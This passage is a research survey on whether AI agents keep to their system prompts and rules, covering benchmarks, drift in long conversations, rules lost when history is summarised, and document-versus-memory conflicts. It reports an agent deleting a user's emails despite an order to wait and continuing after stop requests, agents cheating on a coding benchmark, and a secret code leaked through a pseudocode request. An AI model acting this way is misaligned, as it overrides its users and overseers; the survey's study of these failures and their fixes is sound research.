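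Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that leading models now routinely pass 80% on the first attempt in the older domains. GPT-5.5 scores 79.5% on Princeton HAL's *taubench airline*, which uses a cleaned-up set of tasks.

A newer banking domain is much harder, partly because agents must search a large collection of documents for the relevant procedures. At launch, the best model succeeded on about a quarter of first attempts, and its pass^4 was 9.3%. Giving agents the right documents raised the best first-attempt score only to about 40%, so search was only part of the difficulty. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%.

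Models with similar average success rates can differ greatly in reliability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tests models on 507 business workflows with policies. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, and its pass^20, the chance of succeeding in all 20 attempts at a task, was 47.5%. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, pass^20 would be close to zero, so it must succeed almost every time on roughly half of the tasks and fail often on the rest. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of single attempts, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%, so more of its successes came on tasks that it sometimes fails. Developers can find a consistent failure with one test, but an occasional failure may not appear until customers use the agent.

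Success on these tests is an imperfect measure of how well agents follow rules. An agent can process a return correctly without first getting the explicit confirmation that the policy requires, so *CXBench* (2026) scores the process separately from the outcome. An agent can also follow every rule and still fail because it misunderstood the customer. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) reports a stricter test with 555 tasks, where an agent must pass every check for a task. The checks can cover the order of its actions and the records it must leave alone. Sixteen systems scored between 64% and 84%.

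### Questions outside the agent's job

Many system prompts limit an agent to one subject. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 such agents, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and tested whether they refused general-knowledge questions. They asked 3,351 questions directly, then had another model rewrite each one to resemble a request within the agent's job. They also asked questions that the agents should answer, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

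Most of the open models failed to refuse off-topic questions that were disguised. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, refused 70% of direct off-topic questions but only 4% of disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest closed models of 2025, refused at least 95% of both kinds.

Lei and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder after the user's question, telling the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and respond appropriately. The reminder didn't repeat the agent's purpose, which the system prompt stated. The table gives percentages without and with this reminder.

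| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Direct off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 69.7 → 98.4 | 4.2 → 85.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 84.6 → 86.2 | 81.9 → 99.8 | 24.0 → 96.8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 98.4 → 99.3 | 63.4 → 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 → 56.6 | 98.9 → 100 | 37.3 → 93.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 → 37.1 | 94.2 → 97.4 | 18.2 → 69.3 |

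With the reminder, Llama, Qwen, Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma all refused far more off-topic questions. The reminder had almost no downside for Llama and Qwen, but Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemma also began turning away many of the customers they were supposed to serve. A developer who measured only off-topic refusals would have missed this.

A second method had the model reduce the question to its shortest form before responding, which should remove the disguise. This raised Llama's refusal rate on disguised questions to 37%, much less than the reminder did, and left Gemma's about the same.

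### A rule file that is out of date

In all these tests, a request or an instruction pulls against the rule, but facts can too. Coding agents read a project's rule file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, before they start work. The agent software inserts the file in a user message ahead of the task, so it isn't strictly a system prompt, but it serves much the same purpose.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify Python's print command for messages when every module used its logging system. Each convention was in the file for some projects and in the code for others, so a model's bias toward one convention couldn't decide the result. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex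 CLI, then added a feature to each project.

When the file conflicted with the code, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies, but 86% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in two of 80. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

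Xu and Wu next added one sentence to the user's instruction file. It told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, the rewriting stopped, and every run passed its tests.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, since the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. That fits the results, but they didn't vary how the file reached the model. A simpler explanation may be that the agent couldn't tell from the feature request whether the team had abandoned the rule or hadn't yet applied it. One of Claude Code's replies described the existing modules as going against the file, which would be a sensible reading if the team were partway through a change. The added sentence removed this ambiguity, whichever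 explanation is correct.

The sentence also worked far better than the general statement of priorities in *IHEval*. It describes the exact conflict the agent will meet, and the models are two years newer than those in *IHEval*.

### Arbitrary rules and tidy tests

These tests don't give a single rate of obedience, partly because their rules differ so much. A rule to write in capital letters has no obvious purpose, and a user who asks for lower case is doing nothing wrong, so a model might reasonably treat the later request as an update. Formatting conflicts may therefore understate how well models follow rules that make sense. The results of McCauley and colleagues offer some support for this, since models resisted instructions in tool results 80% of the time when the instructions were to expose information, but only 50% of the time when they were to change the format of the reply. However,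 models also often broke a ban on all tools, even though that rule is sensible.

Other features of the tests probably make agents look more obedient than they are in practice. The scenarios in *IH-BENCHMARK* have a single user turn, so they don't measure any decline over a conversation. A determined user can also get a model that scores well to break its rules. Lei and colleagues got flagship models to answer off-topic questions by disguising the questions further.

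Tests with a written policy also assume that the policy is right. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that τ-bench counts any departure from the policy as an error. But real instructions go out of date. Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public code repositories, which found that 23% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. An agent that followed those files exactly would score well on obedience but sometimes do the wrong thing.

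## Do the rules hold as a conversation grows longer?

Most tests of conflicting instructions end after one reply, but a working agent may write hundreds of replies in a session under the same system prompt. More turns mean more chances to break a rule, even if the prompt works as well on the last turn as on the first. The prompt may also lose some of its effect as the conversation grows. Test results often don't separate these two causes of broken rules, although restating the rules can help only with the second.

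### Small error rates add up

If an agent follows all its rules on 98% of turns, and failures on different turns are independent, the chance that a session of n turns has no violations is 0.98ⁿ. For 50 turns, this is about 36%. For 95% of 50-turn sessions to have no violations, the agent would have to follow all its rules on 99.9% of turns.

Real failures often cluster, as they did in Guy's repeated trials of business workflows. An average violation rate of 2% per turn can mean that the agent breaks a rule on every turn in 2% of sessions and never in the other 98%.

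*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests recent models for undesirable behaviour such as flattery. All 15 models tested on both single queries and longer conversations failed at least one check in a larger share of the conversations. Grok 4.7, for example, failed on 32% of queries and in 39% of conversations. If each reply had an independent 32% chance of failing, even two-reply conversations would contain a failure 54% of the time (1 − 0.68²). The lower observed rate suggests that failures cluster in certain conversations, though the comparison is rough because the two tests use different material.

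### Early evidence of drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French or to sound joyful. At each round, the researchers swapped the partner's message for a test question and scored the reply with a short program, such as a language detector. In 200 of these conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's. It had never seen its partner's prompt, so it was presumably imitating the partner's messages.

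Li and colleagues proposed that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. They measured the total share of attention that went to the prompt in one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model. This share stayed roughly level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. As they point out, this shows only that attention and compliance fall together. Compliance improved when they artificially raised the prompt's share, so attention can affect compliance. But extra attention to the prompt might help even if compliance had fallen for another reason.

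In the same year, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SysBench*, tested 16 models on 500 system prompts, with five user messages each. Their session stability rate measures how far a model gets before its first violation. If Rₙ is the share of sessions in which the first n replies all follow the rules, then

session stability rate = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅) / 5

GPT-4o had the highest rate, 54.4%. Compounding alone would produce a fall in Rₙ of this size, because a session that has failed once stays failed, so Rₙ can never rise as n grows. GPT-4o followed all the relevant rules in 76.4% of individual replies. If each reply had that same independent chance of following the rules, R₅ would be 0.764⁵, or about 26%. The actual R₅ was 34% in conversations whose messages built on each other and 26% in those whose messages were unrelated.

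Dividing each Rₙ by the one before it gives the pass rate on turn n among sessions with no earlier violation, which is a better test for decay. The table shows percentages for the conversations whose messages built on each other.

| Turn | GPT-4o, no violation so far | GPT-4o, pass rate on this turn | Qwen2.5-72B, no violation so far | Qwen2.5-72B, pass rate on this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8 | 85 | 78.7 | 79 |
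| 2 | 68.5 | 81 | 58.1 | 74 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 78 | 41.9 | 72 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 82 | 27.8 | 66 |
| 5 | 33.7 | 78 | 16.3 | 59 |

GPT-4o's pass rate barely changes after the second turn, while Qwen's keeps falling. Compounding can't explain Qwen's decline. If anything, the sessions with the hardest rules should drop out early and raise the later figures. The later messages may have been harder, but GPT-4o received the same ones.

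Some of the decline may come from the model's own earlier mistakes. When Qin and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with correct ones, its later replies followed the rules more often. The improvement was clearest in conversations whose messages built on each other, and was no larger than chance variation in the others.

### Conversations that run until the model fails

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 150 conversations in which a simulated user switches topics, returns to old ones, and adds, changes or drops rules on matters such as length, format and forbidden words. Each conversation continues until the model has failed three turns in a row, to imitate a user who runs out of patience.

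GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and got 14.1 of them fully right, or 73%. Gemini 3 Pro lasted 16.4 turns, and the weakest of the ten models about 8. If GPT-5 had failed independently on 27% of turns, the average wait for three failures in a row would have been

(1 − 0.27³) / (0.73 × 0.27³) ≈ 68 turns

The conversations ended far sooner, so the failures must have come in clusters. After a failed turn, GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time, although the stopping rule lowers this figure by making every conversation end in failures. The failures probably cluster because many rules stay in force from one turn to the next, and a model that can't satisfy a rule once will probably fail it again. For example, the ten models averaged only 36% on rules to use a keyword an exact number of times. The rules also change and accumulate, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of length.

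The user sets the rules in this benchmark, while the system prompt explains the overall task. Jia and colleagues removed the system prompt for three models on 50 of the conversations and compared the share of turns each model got fully right, averaged over conversations. This share fell from 61.5% to 52.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 46.3% to 43.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, but rose from 35.7% to 37.5% for Llama 4. With so few conversations, the two smaller differences could be noise. Gemini's conversations also shortened from 15.6 turns to 11.0, so the prompt probably did help that model.

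### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

The travel-expenses agent must give a section number with every answer and must never approve a claim. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) argues that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as a session grows longer but keep following requirements. That would be worrying because many security rules are prohibitions, such as never revealing a password. An operator who checked only for a required line in each reply would not notice that the agent had broken a prohibition.

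Gamage ran 4,416 trials in which a model used simulated tools to investigate a fault in a web application. On turn 2, the model read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions. It had to begin each reply with "STATUS:", end with an audit tag and include an incident number. It had to avoid bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". On a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

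Twelve models completed the task with and without descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Two of the models also completed it with neutral tool descriptions of similar length in place of the cloud-computing ones. The table gives the percentage of Mistral Large 3's reports that followed each rule.

| Turn of the report | No bullet points, plain | No bullet points, extra tools | No code blocks, plain | Incident number, both versions |
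|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 53 | 53 | 93 | 100 |
| 13 | 37 | 37 | 73 | 100 |
| 16 | 33 | 43 | 77 | 100 |
| 20 | 27 | 33 | 80 | 100 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 53 | 100 |

In the plain version, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while every report contained the incident number. The difference between these two rules is large and clear, but the evidence that prohibitions and requirements differ in general is much weaker.

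Gamage reports results for individual rules over time for only four models. Mistral kept to its other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time in the plain version. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. NVIDIA's Nemotron showed no steady trend on bullet points, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials. The finding is therefore mostly about bullet points, which models often use by default in technical reports. In Jia and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, models followed bans on particular words 89% of the time on average, more than any of the other 11 kinds of rule.

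The rules also reached the model in a tool result rather than in the system prompt. Tool results rank lowest in the instruction hierarchy, so the model may have given the rules less weight. All eight rules concerned formatting or wording. Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords has the same structure, but leaves testing this to future work.

Like Li and colleagues, Gamage attributes the failures to attention. In Gamage's explanation, the policy file receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the context fills up, until the model reverts to its default behaviour. Gamage did not measure attention, which the companies' interfaces don't expose. The main evidence is a statistical analysis of 4,004 trials, in which the number of tokens in the context predicted failure but the number of turns did not.

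Other results from the same experiment fit this explanation poorly. The extra 10,000 tokens reduced Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5, but from turn 10 onwards it complied as often with them as without them, or slightly more often. In the third arm, neutral text accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. For those two models, the content of the extra text mattered more than its length.

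Models may instead be copying their own earlier replies. Every reply with an incident number gives the model another example of meeting the requirement, and every reply with bullet points gives it an example of breaking the ban. A reply that obeys the ban has no such distinctive feature to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from that of attention, and suggests giving models earlier replies that all follow the rules to see whether the decline disappears. Qin and colleagues' results with corrected histories hint that some of the decline would disappear.

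### Knowing a rule without following it

Newer models seem to decline less, at least over short conversations. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A user states a rule once, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and later asks questions that invite longer answers. The models followed the rule and completed the task 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, averaging 62.4% and losing 10 points between those turns.

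Zhu and Yuan also copied each conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to state the rule. The model could do so in 88.6% of the failures, so "forgetting" is the wrong word for most of them. But a direct question draws the model's attention to the rule, so a correct answer doesn't show that the rule had any influence while the model was writing the reply that broke it.

A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of how it comes to break a rule. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, took conflicts between a system message and a user message from the IHEval benchmark and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two messages. When a model broke the system's rule, a second model read its reasoning and classified the first step that went wrong. In an identifying failure, the model never mentioned the relevant instruction. In a resolving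 failure, it mentioned both instructions but gave priority to the wrong one. In a carrying-out failure, it reached the right decision but wrote a reply that went against it.

On formatting and wording rules, failures generally became more common as the distance grew, and their apparent cause changed. When Qwen3.6 35B failed with nothing inserted, its reasoning usually mentioned both instructions but chose the wrong one. With more exchanges in between, its reasoning increasingly left out the system's rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke safety rules, its reasoning usually reached the right decision but its reply didn't follow it. In one example, the system message contained a secret access code that the reply must not include, and the user asked for the system's instructions to be described in pseudocode, a program-like outline. The model's reasoning included a statement that the access code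 must not appear, but the outline contained it anyway. Kariyappa and Suh point out that written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, so these categories describe the models' text and may not match the underlying causes.

Kariyappa and Suh also tested Gemma 4 31B, the model that almost never broke a rule in Gamage's experiment. The system message told it to respond only in English, and the last user message asked it to rewrite its previous response in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange inserted, and never with eight. When asked whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, even after eight exchanges.

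Gamage's users never asked for anything that a rule forbade, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results. A long conversation alone barely changed Gemma's compliance, but it made the model much less likely to follow the English rule when a request conflicted with it. That finding comes from one rule and one request, and Gemma broke relatively few rules in the larger set of conflicts.

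### Restating the rules

If a rule loses influence as it gets further back in the conversation, repeating it should help. In 2024, Li and colleagues repeated the system prompt before some of the user's messages. This helped most in the later rounds, but it took up a good deal of the context window and slightly lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral, the points at which compliance with the bullet-point ban drops below half, but did not test whether this works in any of the three arms.

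Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on recent models in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on an 18-item clinical questionnaire to measure how far the behaviour had moved from the assigned persona.

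Repeating the full persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%. A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt reduced it by 22% to 27%. The researchers found no evidence that waiting for signs of drift worked better than sending the text on a fixed schedule. Each message stayed in the context for only one reply, so a permanent reminder might reduce drift more.

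A tailored correction worked much better and reduced drift by 87%, though none of the methods eliminated it. Another model compared the student's latest ratings with those from the start of the conversation, then wrote two to four sentences on what to change. The figure probably overstates the benefit, because the corrections targeted the same 18 ratings that Leins and colleagues used to measure success. The percentages also may not apply to a rule that an agent either follows or breaks, because an agent can keep to a persona more or less closely.

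Specific reminders also did better in Kariyappa and Suh's tests on formatting and wording rules. A fixed warning to obey the higher-ranked instruction, placed after the conflicting message, sharply reduced violations, and a warning that described the actual conflict reduced them further. The best method had the model check its draft against the rules and rewrite it if necessary, which removed between 81% and 99% of violations, depending on the model.

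These checks have drawbacks. Reviewing every draft made Gemma's typical response 48% slower, while checking for conflicts in parallel with the reply made it 17% slower. On harmless requests, the parallel check almost never raised a false alarm with Gemma, but it did so 12% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fixed warning sometimes made Sonnet less compliant with safety rules.

A developer can also save space by sending a reminder only when it is relevant. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose program inserts a short message just before a decision that often goes wrong, such as when the agent is about to declare a task finished too early. In early trials, the agent obeyed these reminders noticeably more often when they were sent as user messages rather than system messages, though the paper gives no figures for this. The best choice may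 depend on the model, since Laddha and colleagues found the opposite in gpt-oss.

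## What happens to the rules when an agent's history is summarised?

In the tests of long conversations, the rule was still in the context window when the model stopped following it. In a longer session, the rule can disappear from the window. When an agent's history grows too long to fit, the agent software replaces it with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

### What survives a summary

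*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, summarises its history. After every reply, the program compares the number of tokens in use with a limit, which most coding agents set at 90% to 95% of the context window. Once the history reaches the limit, the program asks the model to summarise what it has done, what comes next and which user constraints should persist. It then starts a fresh context containing only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

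Whether a rule survives summarisation depends on where it was written. The program running the agent restores the system prompt word for word, but a rule from a user's message or a file survives only if the summary restates it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave three models the same company policies in different places. Summarising the history raised the rate of violations by 50 percentage points when the policy was in a user message, 45 points when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 points when it was in a tool result, but did not raise it when the policy was in the system message.

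The summaries are also very short. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that summaries were about the same length, a few hundred tokens, whether the history was 10,000 tokens or 100,000. A summary of the longer history has to cover ten times as much material in the same space, which leaves less room for any one rule. If a summary leaves a rule out, later summaries can't bring it back, because the model writes them from the earlier ones.

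### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent's history is summarised, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

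Yue made this diagnosis herself, and it may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files beforehand, but may have missed one. The loss of an earlier instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop.

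Wang and colleagues re-created the situation in 100 sessions, using gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summary prompt. The agent reviewed a mailbox under an instruction to wait for approval. At 100,000 tokens, the program compacted the history and sent a neutral message such as "continue". The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but did so afterwards in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. In one failed session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

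### How many rules survive?

Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on longer jobs, using a benchmark called ProgramBench. The agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write its own version. The first user message sets three rules. The agent must not copy the original's code or program file into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original program that doesn't derive from or wrap the existing one. A second model checked every summary for each rule.

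On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and all three in 80% of its summaries. GPT-5.4 left out an average of 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. GPT-5.3-Codex probably accounts for some of the increase from the first summary to the tenth, because it summarised its history more often than the other models when the token limit was low and so produced more of the late summaries.

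Rules did better in real work. Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, and found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. The losses depended on the kind of constraint:

- Summaries lost 6% of feature requirements, which specify what to build.
- They lost 36% of process instructions, such as to pause for review between phases.
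- They lost 37% of scope exclusions, such as not to touch a certain file.

With a second judge model, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, with the same large gap between feature requirements and the other two kinds. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary mainly covers what is needed to continue the task, and that the model can continue without the rules, though perhaps not correctly. Feature requirements are also easier to recover, because they are often visible in the code the agent has already written.

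Wang and colleagues report a much lower survival rate of 17%. They added one of 15 rules, such as not to send emails on the user's behalf, to the first message of long recorded histories and then shortened the histories. The 17% is an average over eight shortening methods. Two of these cut text instead of summarising it and kept almost no rules. Most of the others used open models, which did much worse than GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the percentage of rules that survived with two of the models and two summary prompts, one general and one with a section for constraints.

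| Type of history | gpt-oss-120b, general | gpt-oss-120b, constraints section | GPT-5.4-mini, general | GPT-5.4-mini, constraints section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18.5 | 36.3 | 53.7 | 88.4 |
| Web research | 8.4 | 19.6 | 26.0 | 98.0 |
| Chat | 1.3 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini did better even though its histories were more than twice as long (220,000 tokens against 100,000). The constraints section helped a great deal on tool use and research, but not on chat. Each chat history combined more than a hundred separate conversations, so a rule from the first message was easy to lose.

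The two studies also count different kinds of constraint. Feature requirements make up over a third of the constraints from real sessions, and Wang and colleagues have no equivalent. About 64% of the process instructions and scope exclusions in the real sessions survived. Also, when a rule is added to a history recorded without it, nothing later in the history repeats it, whereas an agent that is following a rule may mention it again. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that came with real coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

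The share of rules that survives also depends on the length of the history and of the summary. With tool-use histories of only 10,000 tokens, the best methods kept about 90% of the rules. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, survival fell from 88% to 23%. A survival rate from one of these studies is therefore a poor guide to how many rules an agent with a different model, prompt or window would keep.

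### Do agents break the rules they lose?

Salle and colleagues write in their main text that cheating on ProgramBench began before the agent's history was first summarised, which would mean that lost rules didn't start it. The counts in their appendix support this only for Claude Opus 4.6, which had already broken a rule by then in 10 of its 12 cheating runs. GPT-5.4 had done so in 1 of 11, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10.

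Salle and colleagues then followed each rule from one summary to the next in runs that had no violations before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases when the latest summary omitted it and in 0.3% when the summary included it. With only 26 violations in total, this difference could easily be due to chance. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 29% of the lost rules that came up again and 19% of the preserved ones, but this difference could also be due to chance.

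Chen's experiment gives a clearer answer because every session ends with a request for something forbidden. For example, an agent might learn of a policy against emailing anyone outside the company, do some harmless work, and then be asked to send a contract to an outside lawyer. None of the seven models broke the policy when they could see the full history. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions overall. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

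To test the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the policy 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when it was restored. GLM-5.1's good record therefore came from the summaries it wrote. In another test, it broke the policies in 7% of sessions when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

Losing a rule therefore matters most when a later request pushes the agent towards breaking it. On ProgramBench, an agent that had lost the rules could still write the program honestly. Training can also make up for a lost rule. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

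### Losing track of the task

Compaction can also damage an agent's work even when the rules stay in place. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the system prompt and the task word for word and compressed only the rest of the history. For each of 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, they stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models cut the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. It then succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. Some failures may be due to a strict step limit, since the agent got only as many steps as the original run had needed from that point.

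The results depended on where the agent's progress was stored. When compaction came three quarters of the way through a task instead of a quarter, success fell from 53% to 35% on web research but rose from 64% to 86% on coding. A coding agent can reopen the files it has changed, but the evidence from a web search is mostly in the history. This probably also explains why the frequency of compaction had little effect on Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.4's scores on Salle and colleagues' tasks, which all let agents save their work in files.

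Failed runs were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary left out something critical. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, an error that was more common in runs that ended too early than in runs that used up all their steps.

### Keeping the rules in place

The simplest remedy is to ask for better summaries, but this helps only partly. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the general prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. On the chat histories, the survival rate for constraints rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3-30B.

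Pinning is more reliable. The software stores the rules separately from the history and puts them back after every summary, as it already does with the system prompt. In Chen's main experiment, this brought violations back to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the policy was in the full history. Putting the policy in the system prompt prevented violations just as well, but an operator can do that only with rules known in advance.

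To recognise rules that users add as they go, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list, which the software attached to the summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the rules, depending on the type of history. They also asked a model to choose between an action that followed a rule and one that broke it. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, close to chance, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list attached.

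The method did worst on rules about actions, the kind that Yue gave, missing 12% of them. As described, it also never removes rules from its list. An instruction to wait for approval should lapse once the user approves, so a working product would need a way to remove expired rules.

Restoring a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Wang and colleagues found that when the first message after compaction repeated the instruction to wait, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. One possible reason for the remaining deletions is that some summaries still described the task as deleting emails.

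Another approach is to save the history to a file so that the agent can look up what the summary left out. Salle and colleagues tried this, including the file's location in each summary. It didn't improve scores for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether more rules survived. This method depends on the agent deciding to open the file. Having the software reload a short file of rules after every summary would amount to pinning, but none of the four studies tested pinning in that form.

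None of them tested checks in code either. Chen notes that existing systems for policing agents' actions tend to assume that the rule is still present when the agent acts. A program with its own copy of the rule can enforce it even if the summary leaves it out. For example, if an email tool deletes messages only after the user clicks a button, no summary can remove that step. On ProgramBench, all 26 violations in the comparison of lost and preserved rules were of the ban on internet access, so cutting off the network would have prevented them all.

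In some ProgramBench runs, the agent reproduced the existing project's structure and exact file names without going online, apparently from memorised training data. Cutting off the network would therefore not have enforced the rule that the program must be original.

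## Can an instruction make a model use a document instead of its memory?

Researchers test whether a model's answer came from a document or from memory by giving the model a document that contradicts what it learned in training. Suppose the travel-expenses agent's policy set the dinner limit at 35 euros instead of 50, but the limit in the model's training data was nearly always 50. The model's answer would then show which source it used.

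Early experiments of this kind seemed to contradict each other. Models often ignored the document in some experiments and nearly always followed it in others.

### Swapped names

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automatically created conflicts between a passage and a model's memorised knowledge. They took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced every mention of that answer in the accompanying passage. In one example, the altered passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

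They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

memorisation ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s is the share that give the substitute. The ratio excludes replies that give neither. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, its ratio is 20/70, or about 29%.

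Results varied widely with the model's training. A version of Google's T5 trained on a general collection of questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, compared with up to 75% for one trained on news questions. On questions like those in the training data, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

These models had no instruction about which source to use, and they relied more on memory if the passages in their training data often lacked the answer. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

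### Passages written from scratch

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage made it too easy for a model to dismiss. One of their swapped passages describes London as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument. They instructed ChatGPT to answer from the passage, but it answered Washington D.C.

They then had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the wrong answers, and tested eight models. On simple factual questions where every passage contradicted the model's memory, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2 and under 5% for each of the five open models. The ratio varied much more on yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for the small open model Vicuna-7B.

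*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) sums up the disagreement in two numbers. Models kept the memorised answer about 47% of the time in the earlier work and followed the text about 96% of the time in the later work. Each number summarises a wide range of results. For example, the 96% matches ChatGPT's result on factual questions but not PaLM 2's.

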